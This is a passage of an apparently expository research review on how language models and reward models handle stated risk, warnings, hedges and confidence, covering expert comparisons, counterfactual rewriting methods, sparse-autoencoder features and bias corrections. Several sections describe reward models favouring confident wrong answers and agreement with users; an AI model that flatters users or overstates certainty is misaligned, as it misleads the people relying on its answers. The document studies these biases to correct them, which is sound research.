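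Sonnet's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Murray and colleagues therefore compare it to the more conservative experts, who expected AI to add less risk, and warn that its totals may be too low. Small differences compound because the factors are multiplied together. If three quantities are each 40% too low, the total is $0.6^3$, or about 22%, of what it should be. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as Sonnet's.

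Lorenz and Fritz put the same ransomware questions to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and compared the answers with the same human panel. This time Opus 4.1 estimated higher quantities than the experts did when the attackers had more capable AI, while GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the experts. In another comparison, on the chance of developing malware with AI help, Opus 4.1 was on average 12.8 points above one human panel and GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of it. But a second human panel was 16.6 points below the first, so both models would appear to overstate the risk if compared with the second panel.

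These differences have several ordinary reasons. A probability can't exceed 100%, but the number of attackers has no upper limit, and the human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. The procedures differed too, since Sonnet answered in a single round, while Lorenz and Fritz's models revised their answers after seeing a summary of the others. The subject also matters. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both gave about half the human median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under high warming.

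One striking gap came from an unclear question. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the imaginary experts multiplied the two to get $165,000 per successful attack, but the question was about the size of the payment when a victim does pay. Someone checking for false reassurance might have mistaken the lower figure for it. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median.

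Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, found a more consistent gap. Five models and 50 professionals rated 18 descriptions of a supplier's security measures from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). The models averaged 1.94 and the professionals 3.60. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but they had no record of which suppliers were later attacked, so the result shows only that the models gave lower ratings than the professionals. The descriptions were mostly favourable and supposedly came from the supplier itself, and experienced professionals may not have taken them at face value. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points.

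The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the professionals', so the two groups ranked the descriptions in a similar order. Adding three points to every model rating would leave the correlation at exactly 0.81. A correlation, like a paired prompt, therefore cannot detect an error that affects every answer equally.

### When 241 models agree

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers had answered the same question. Their median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% answered between 0% and 70%.

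The models' agreement is not evidence that 10% is right, because models that learned from similar text can share a mistake. Nobody can score the 10% against outcomes, but where outcomes are available, models do share mistakes. On 28 of the 287 questions that Wang, Wang and Deng scored, none of the eight models they tested with search did better than a constant forecast of 50%. In one case, published forecasts had all overestimated a film's opening, and searching the web returned the same wrong consensus.

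Kauk also measured how repeatable the answers were, using the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models and their settings, and not from chance differences between runs. It was 0.54 for a single run, so nearly half of the variation was noise. For the average of five runs it was 0.85, which is what the standard formula for averaging $k$ runs predicts:

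$$\frac{k \times 0.54}{1 + (k-1) \times 0.54} = \frac{2.70}{3.16} \approx 0.85 \quad \text{for } k = 5$$

Averaging also makes the models look a little more alike, because it removes noise that remains in each researcher's single answer. This explains only a small part of the contrast, since from these figures the models' single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for their averages and 23 for the researchers.

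Repeatable answers make it easier to detect a shift between two prompts, but they don't show whether a figure is right or where it came from. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, which suggests that some models were repeating published estimates. But raters might also have preferred a figure that sounds neither complacent nor hysterical. Either influence could produce a narrow cluster around 10%.

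Kauk used one English prompt and selected chat, instruction-following and reasoning models, so the results don't show how much of the figure comes from training text and how much from tuning. Newer models' estimates were closer to one another than older models' were, but newer models may share more training text, more similar tuning methods or both. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Those models tend to be more capable, but without outcomes, their higher estimates can't be shown to be more accurate. Testing more wordings would show how much the 10% estimate depends on the prompt. Finding the estimate's source would also require testing base models, whose calibration can differ from that of their tuned versions.

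### From a number to a word

A model can have the right probability and still describe it badly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested the description separately by giving nine models lists of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, as if another system had produced them. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The topics included floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations.

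GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty. The scores measure whether a model used stronger phrases for higher values, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model uses "unlikely" for the right number. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the likelihood phrases with published ranges. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's choices were off by 0.08 on average, and most other models' were off by 0.24 or more. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, GPT-5.4 by only about 0.01.

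The low score for certainty is less worrying than it looks, because even the most uncertain forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. It would be reasonable to call all of them "somewhat certain". When the researchers measured certainty by the variance of each forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

Most of the models were small, and some of their difficulty might have come from extracting an estimate from 100 numbers. But supplying the main figures directly didn't improve the scores, which suggests that the models had trouble choosing the words. High-stakes topics such as cancer also had no consistent effect on the scores, which a general tendency to sound alarming about serious harms would not explain well.

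Readers can also misinterpret a stated risk. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) warns that if a clinical chatbot calls a side effect "unlikely", the patient may think it rarer than the chatbot estimates. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and the chatbot estimates 10% but writes "unlikely", which the patient takes to mean 3%. A Brier score calculated from the chatbot's estimate would not reflect this seven-point error, even though the patient would act on the 3%.

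## How can a reward model's score be traced to cautious language?

Finding an error in a stated risk doesn't show that raters caused it. A reward model provides more direct evidence, because it learns its scores from raters' judgments. But it gives each answer a single number, and two answers usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes mattered and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet didn't, but the standard Bradley-Terry model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons.

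### Why average scores mislead

The naive method subtracts the average score of answers without a warning from the average score of answers with one. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for every 100 words and nothing for warnings. If answers with warnings average 250 words and the others average 180, warnings will seem to add 0.7 points.

Differences in topic can cause the opposite error. Suppose another reward model gives every medical answer 2 points and every cooking answer 3, with or without a warning. If 80 of 100 medical answers and 10 of 100 cooking answers contain warnings, the average score is 2.11 with a warning and 2.82 without, so warnings seem to lower the score by 0.7 points.

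Real preference data has the same problem. In one set of 1,000 pairs described in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred answers contained 37% more hedge words than the rejected ones, but they were also 29% longer. The preferred answers had 4.4 hedge words per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones had 4.1, so most of the extra hedging came with the extra length. Exclamation marks also appeared in 41% of the preferred answers and in none of the rejected ones.

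Counting particular phrases isn't enough to trace a reward model's score to cautious language. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports hedges, refusals and referrals in many low-reward answers and counts such features. One of its examples of hedging is "It's crucial", which expresses emphasis rather than doubt. Even a perfect count would not separate the effect of a phrase from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it.

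### Rewriting each answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, instead estimate how much the score would change if one attribute changed and everything else stayed the same. This is the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $R$ is the reward, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same answer with and without the attribute. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions, so the researchers ask a language model to write the other, changing only the attribute.

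Language models also make changes they weren't asked for when they rewrite an answer. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos. If the original has typos and the rewrite doesn't, the difference in score includes the effect of better spelling. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the answer a second time to restore the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have corrected spelling, so its effect cancels.

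For an answer $y$ that starts with a warning, the estimated effect is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

where $\text{Re}(y,0)$ means "rewrite $y$ without the warning" and $\text{Re}(y,1)$ means "rewrite $y$ with one". For an answer that starts without a warning, it is

$$R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$$

The average over all the answers is the estimate of the ATE.

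Here is an invented example. A reward model gives 0.3 points for a warning and up to 1 point for tidy writing. Answers with warnings tend to come from careful writers, and rewriting makes all the answers tidy. With equal numbers of each kind, the average scores might be:

| Original answer | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a warning | 3.0 | 2.9 (warning removed) | 3.2 (warning restored) |
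| Has no warning | 2.1 | 3.2 (warning added) | 2.9 (warning removed again) |

The naive estimate is $3.0 - 2.1 = 0.9$. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 0.1 for the top row and 1.1 for the bottom row, an average of 0.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.3 in both rows, which is correct. By the Bradley-Terry formula, estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would mean that raters prefer the answer with the warning 71%, 65% and 57% of the time, respectively.

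Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction. For example, the language model must be as likely to fix typos when it adds a warning as when it removes one. Second, the side effects must change the score by the same amount with or without the attribute. If fixing typos raised the score more in an answer with a warning, the side effects wouldn't cancel.

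They tested the method on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, so its true effect should be close to zero. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. One review with typos scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would have attributed the whole 2-point gain to the change of first letter.

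In a second test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and estimated the effect of length on its score. They then made long reviews in the data increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate followed this correlation closely. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate remained stable.

The naive method gave much larger estimates of length's effect than the double rewrite did on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of the naive method. They also measured sentiment, complexity and helpfulness, but not warnings or hedges. The double rewrite is cheap enough to extend to these, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

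### When a warning changes the content

Caution is harder to rewrite than the first letter of a review, because adding a warning makes an answer longer and removing one makes it shorter. The change in length therefore depends on the direction of the rewrite. If the extra words alone raise the score by 0.1 points, the double rewrite will count that 0.1 as part of the warning's effect. One remedy is to add an equally long neutral sentence to the same answer and subtract its effect. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses matched control rewrites like this for verbosity and emoji, but not for hedging.

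A warning can also contain facts that a second rewrite won't recover. Suppose an answer says not to take more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours because it can damage the liver. The first rewrite removes this warning, and the second has to add one without access to the original. It might produce "Always consult your doctor before taking medicine", which doesn't mention a dose. The comparison then measures the value of a generic referral instead of the specific, useful warning in the original answer.

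Hedges cause a similar problem, because they change how certain a claim is. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how accurate an updated AI model will be. The plain answer is about 70%. A second version, meant to differ only in having more superficial credibility, adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will be close to 70%, which is a new claim that the question doesn't directly support.

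He and colleagues use two edits to test explanations of a reward model's preferences. They add the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Explanations written by GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time on three reward models. A plausible explanation of why a cautious answer won is therefore weak evidence until someone edits the answer and scores it again.

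An explanation can pass the test in both directions, with the score rising when a feature is added and falling when it is removed, even if an edit also changes the answer's content. One test question asked how many legs a MacBook has. The lower-scoring answer was four, and the proposed explanation was that the reward model scores answers higher when they clarify the context to avoid misunderstanding. Adding a clarification to that answer raised its score by 5.56, but removing the clarification from the correct answer lowered its score by only 0.33. The addition probably also corrected the error about the legs, so most of the 5.56 increase may be due to accuracy.

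*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome, which prompts a language model to list the attributes that should determine quality for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Crome then makes one of these better or worse in an existing answer and trains the reward model to prefer the better version. For other features, such as length and format, it attaches a pair of answers to an unrelated question instead of trying to write two versions with identical content. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so Crome trains the reward model to treat them as a tie, even if one is longer or better formatted.

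Crome uses this approach because paraphrasing an answer to change only its style can accidentally change its content, and changing the content often changes the style. With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, Crome raised accuracy at choosing the better answer on a set of safety questions from 77.5% to 87.1%. Every version that included ties beat the version without them.

A warning is part of an accurate answer when the danger is real and padding at best when it isn't, so it doesn't belong permanently on either side of Crome's division. A rubric for stated risk should therefore include "describes the danger correctly" rather than "contains a warning". *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) offers a simple model for testing this. It replaces only the final answer in a worked math solution, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and checks that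 the score moves in the correct direction. The equivalent test here would change whether the danger is real and keep the warning the same.

### Looking for a caution feature inside the model

Rewriting treats the reward model as a black box. Researchers can also open it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes a model's internal activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as computer code or an insult. For activations $\mathbf{x}$, the autoencoder calculates

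$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest feature values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and $\mathbf{b}$ so that the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is as close as possible to $\mathbf{x}$.

A reward model usually ends in a linear head, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the head uses the features directly, the reward is

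$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

and the difference between two answers is the sum of $w_i \Delta z_i$, where $\Delta z_i$ is the change in feature $i$. Suppose adding a warning raises the score by 0.3. This sum might attribute 0.20 to a feature for danger, 0.15 to one for long answers and −0.05 to all the others combined.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model of this kind. They trained an autoencoder on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 model, discarded the later layers, and trained the remaining layers and a new linear head on preference data. The readable design didn't reduce accuracy. Their 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge answers, while GPT-4.1 scored 72.3.

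The feature labels are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o wrote them after reading text that activated each feature. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations", but one of its examples is a stock closing line inviting more questions. Another feature, "Derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight, and its examples include "And if you die, don't say I didn't warn you." A reader could mistake this for a penalty on warnings, but the sentence is more flippant than cautious.

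To test their features, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one related to safety. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and barely moved for other answers, so the feature is selective. But increasing a positive weight always raises the score wherever the feature is active, so the test can't show which aspect of a safe answer the feature represents.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested features by altering the data used to train the reward model. For each feature, they added up its activations over the preferred answers in a safety dataset, $h^+$, and over the rejected answers, $h^-$, and calculated

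$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, which left 32 features.

The researchers used these 32 features to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers. They swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on some of those pairs and trained new reward models. These are the results for the smaller of two models after swapping 5% of the labels:

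| How they chose the pairs | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No swaps | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By difference in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features identified pairs that mattered for safety but not for chat. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest feature scores also raised safety accuracy slightly, to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% for removing pairs at random.

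What the features represent is less clear. GPT-4o described the top-ranked one as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but its score of +0.59 means it was more active in the preferred answers. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of such material, including refusals. In the dataset, safety also includes refusing harmful requests, so these features may have little to do with warning people about danger. It would help to know whether a simple search for refusal phrases could have found the same pairs.

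A check of this kind changed the interpretation of another result. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems and trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations for these texts. A selected subset of the autoencoder's features separated the two groups well. Without the check, it would have been easy to call them features for good reasoning.

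Of the high-reward attempts, 99% put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward attempts and 453 for low-reward ones. A classifier that saw only word frequencies ranked a random high-reward attempt above a random low-reward one about 83% of the time. Another classifier did so about 70% of the time using only the attempt's length, whether it had a boxed answer, and whether its reasoning section was properly closed. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether the solution is complete.

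"Mostly" may be too strong. The word classifier did just as well without the words related to boxes and answers, so other differences in vocabulary must matter too. The 70% figure also varied a lot between subsets of the data. A safer conclusion is that simple differences in the text can separate the groups about as well as something that looks like reasoning. Although the autoencoder was used on a language model, a supposed warning feature in a reward model needs the same check, because it could be tracking length, medical vocabulary or a polite closing line.

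Naming the features in advance only partly helps. Liu and colleagues looked for features matching seven attributes, including hedging and confidence. In an ordinary autoencoder, the best match had an average correlation of only 0.26 with direct measurements of the text. Training the autoencoder to give each attribute its own feature raised this to 0.55. They also set aside one feature to absorb the side effects of rewriting, much as RATE cancels them. But the hedging feature learned only from natural differences between answers, so it could still be picking up whatever tends to accompany hedges. (Liu and colleagues use their features to remove biases from existing reward models, as *SteerRM* (2026) does for formatting.)

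### Is a false warning still worth points?

Isolating the effect of warnings on the score, even perfectly, isn't enough to show rater pressure towards caution. If a warning raises the score by 0.3 on average, the reward model might be correctly rewarding warnings about real dangers. The increase counts as rater pressure only if it persists when the facts make the warning wrong.

One can test this by crossing two conditions. Suppose one person asks about cleaning a bath with bleach and ammonia, and another about using baking soda and vinegar. Each question gets an answer with and without the sentence "Mixing these gives off a toxic gas." The warning is true of the first mixture and false of the second. The scores might be:

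| Mixture | No warning | Warning | Effect of warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleach and ammonia | 0.4 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Baking soda and vinegar | 1.5 | 1.7 | +0.2 |

Write $D_{\text{real}}$ for the effect of the warning when the hazard is real and $D_{\text{absent}}$ for its effect when there is no hazard. The interaction is the difference between them:

$$I = D_{\text{real}} - D_{\text{absent}} = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$$

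The interaction shows how much the value of a warning depends on the facts. It is positive here, as it should be, but this reward model still gives 0.2 points for a false warning. Reporting only the interaction would hide that. Four invented reward models show the range of possible results:

| What the model rewards | Hazard real | Hazard absent | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only accuracy | +0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
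| Any warning | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Accuracy and warnings | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy and reassurance | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.8 |

The last two have similar interactions but push in opposite directions.

The earlier split of the reward into accuracy, $a$, and everything else, $s$, makes this more precise. Let $s$ be what a warning earns regardless of the facts. A true warning also earns some credit for accuracy, $a_{\text{real}}$, and a false one loses some, $a_{\text{absent}}$:

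$$D_{\text{real}} = s + a_{\text{real}}, \qquad D_{\text{absent}} = s - a_{\text{absent}}$$

If neither accuracy term is negative, then

$$D_{\text{absent}} \le s \le D_{\text{real}}$$

In the cleaning example, $s$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the pressure is towards warnings. For the model that rewards reassurance, it is between −0.9 and −0.1. For the model that rewards only accuracy, the limits allow anything from −0.8 to 0.8, which leaves the direction of the pressure open. Assuming that a true warning gains as much as a false one loses would narrow this down, because $s$ would then be the average of the two effects. But raters may reasonably consider a missed danger much worse than a false alarm.

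Attributing the score to caution requires three controls. First, both questions should also get an answer with a neutral sentence of the same length as the warning, such as one about where to buy the products. Any reward for length cancels in the interaction but not in $D_{\text{absent}}$, so it could account for the 0.2 points. Second, the reward model should score the false claim and the correct one on their own. If "baking soda and vinegar give off a toxic gas" scores higher than the correct statement, the preference may reflect an error about chemistry rather than a preference for caution. Third, the hazard has to be truly absent, because a warning about an unlikely but serious danger can be sensible.

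The test needs many such pairs of questions, with the double rewrite applied separately to real and absent hazards. It should also count how often a warning reverses the ranking of two answers, as *DynaCF* (2026) does when it neutralises tone, length or format. Small rewards for warnings can matter even if few rankings reverse, because preference tuning with a weak penalty magnifies those rewards.

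The same standard applies to features inside the model. A supposed caution feature should add to the score when someone inserts a false warning, and add more than it does for the neutral sentence. For hedges, the test would compare questions that the evidence leaves open with questions that it settles. "I can't be sure" deserves credit when nobody could be sure from the information given, but not when the user asks whether bleach and ammonia are safe to mix.

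## Do raters and reward models favour caution or certainty?

Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, sometimes so much lower that a confident wrong answer scores higher than a hedged correct one. How they treat warnings is much less clear, because most of the research measured hedges, refusals or stated confidence instead.

### The first results

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used an open reward model to score short answers about capital cities, phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic answers ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") 0.82, and hedged answers ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott") −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers means the reward model would favour the plain answer 99.7% of the time.

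The raters' choices were much more even. In the datasets that trained this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Each comparison has one preferred and one rejected answer, so raters preferred a hedged answer about 47% of the time. They preferred emphatic answers about 48% of the time, so they didn't favour emphatic certainty either. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty. But hedged answers may also be wrong more often, in which case the raters were partly penalising mistakes. The reward model's far larger gap may partly come from the test, which used one-line answers made up mostly of the hedge.

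Rewarding plain statements in effect rewards sounding sure, because readers take plain wording as a sign of certainty too. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard trivia questions and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

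Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models score answers that state confidence as a number. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was labelled better or worse in the original dataset.

They then tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during training:

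$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the answer without its confidence line, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 0, a good answer that scores 1 gets a final score of 1.8 at 90% stated confidence and 0.2 at 10%. A bad answer that scores −1 gets −1.8 at 90% and −0.2 at 10%. High confidence now raises the final score only when the answer is better than average.

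On school maths problems, the first remedy cut the calibration error of a Llama 3 model by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary preference tuning, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. This is good evidence that the reward for confidence caused some of the overconfidence. But both remedies rely on the existing preferences to determine which answers are good. If raters preferred "it's probably nothing" to a correct warning, the corrected reward would encourage the model to give that reassurance confidently.

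### A hedge can cost more than an error

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, retested the reward model from Zhou and colleagues' study alongside four newer ones, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and wrote each answer both plainly ("The answer is…") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"). They argue that a reward model that is competent at the task should score the versions in this order:

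$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

$C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $U$ marks a hedge. A hedge may lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one, but any correct answer should still score higher than any incorrect one.

All five reward models broke this order. The table shows how far accuracy, meaning how often the correct answer outscored a wrong one, fell when only the correct answer had a hedge:

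| Reward model | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 9.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 |
| Skywork Llama 8B (the RewardBench 2 leader) | 27.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 |
| Average | 22.6 |

The older model looks best only because it had little accuracy to lose, since it picked the correct answer about half the time even without a hedge. The leading model did worst on maths, where a hedged correct answer outscored a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the hedged one should have scored higher, but on maths it did so only 0.7% of the time. The one clear exception was a set of general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong options, where the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

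The experiment used a single hedge, which adds seven words. Fein and colleagues also found that the four newer reward models penalise long-winded answers, perhaps because their developers overcorrected an earlier preference for length. Seven extra words probably don't explain a 22.6-point drop, but testing a neutral phrase of the same length would have shown how much the added length contributes.

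The required order also assumes the question has a settled answer, but a correct answer to the person with the weak arm includes "I can't be sure from a description".

### Removing the hedge penalty

To reduce the penalty, Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the reward model's internal activations that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones. They ran many pairs of answers through the model and recorded the activations $\mathbf{h}$ in the final layer, just before the model turns them into a score. The *probe* is the average for hedged answers minus the average for plain ones, rescaled to length 1:

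$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\mathbf{m}_{\text{hedged}} - \mathbf{m}_{\text{plain}}}{\lVert \mathbf{m}_{\text{hedged}} - \mathbf{m}_{\text{plain}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_{\text{hedged}}$ and $\mathbf{m}_{\text{plain}}$ are the two averages. Both answers in a pair have the same question and the same content, so most other differences cancel. For any new answer, the researchers then subtract the part of its activations that lies along the probe, a step called *null-space projection*:

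$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If the score is a weighted sum of the activations with weights $\mathbf{w}$, this changes the score by $-\alpha(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})$. Suppose a hedged answer lies at +1 along the probe, a plain one lies at −1, and each step along the probe lowers the score by 2. The hedged answer then loses 4 points relative to the plain one. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes this penalty, setting it to 0.5 reduces the penalty to 2 points, and setting it to 1.5 gives the hedged answer a 2-point advantage.

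For hedges, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 1. The average drop in accuracy went from 22.6 points to about zero. These are the leading model's results on exam questions in 57 subjects:

| Comparison | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| Plain correct answer beats hedged correct answer, when the model ranks the plain answers correctly | 99.7% | 65.4% |
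| The same, when it ranks the plain answers incorrectly | 98.6% | 33.7% |

The last two rows are the most encouraging. Before the projection, the plain version nearly always won. Afterwards, it usually won when the reward model could identify the correct answer and usually lost when it couldn't. But a hedged wrong answer still beat a plain wrong one only about half the time, so the projection removed the penalty on hedging without making the model reward hedges where they were appropriate.

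The correction can also remove useful information. The researchers applied a similar one to the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, and measured how well the highest-scoring label correlated with whether the reward model had picked the right answer. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B, whose preference for high confidence had evidently been partly justified.

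The bias towards agreeing with the user was harder to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of the cases that they judged correctly without the suggestion. On one benchmark, projection cut this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for Skywork Qwen 8B, but it also cut the model's use of correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8%. Ma, Zou and colleagues found much the same trade-off when they trained language models to resist users. A reward for giving frightened patients the reassurance they want may therefore be harder to remove than a penalty for saying "I'm not sure".

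### Fixing one bias can feed another

Fein and colleagues checked that the hedge correction left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%, but they did not train a language model with the corrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains why that training would be a useful check.

They trained a small Llama model against Skywork Llama 8B and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. None of these changes occurred when they trained the model without the length penalty.

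One plausible reason is that hedges add words. The reward model already scored them lower, and with the length penalty, training discouraged them further. Some of the lost accuracy might also come from having less room to reason. Sycophancy did not change significantly, so removing one bias doesn't make every other bias worse.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another bias. In the proof, they keep the reward, the correction and the test answers the same and change only the reference model. Depending on that model, training with the corrected reward can improve the answers, improve them while strengthening another bias, or make them worse. The remedy is to train or select answers with the corrected reward and then measure the other biases. They reviewed 30 published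 corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

The experiment removed a length bias, so it doesn't show what would happen if the hedge penalty were removed. A language model might start to hedge everything, or it might gain reward in some other way, such as agreeing with the user. Anyone using the hedge correction to make stated risks more accurate would need to check the tuned model's answers for both problems.

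### What people rewarded when they rated answers

Reward models only approximate raters, so it helps to look at ratings directly. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how much various qualities of an AI answer mattered to them. They then wrote prompts, received answers from up to four models at once, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

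The researchers estimated what each feature of an answer added to its rating:

$$\text{rating} = A_{\text{conversation}} + M_{\text{model}} + P_{\text{position}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \text{error}$$

The term $A$ absorbs everything that the answers in one conversation share, including the prompt and the person rating them. $M$ and $P$ allow for the model that wrote the answer and for its position on the screen, and each $x_k$ measures one feature of the answer. Each $\beta_k$ is the number of rating points that go with a rise of one standard deviation in feature $k$:

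| Feature | Effect on rating | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | +5.56 | 0.31 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | 0.19 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 0.19 |
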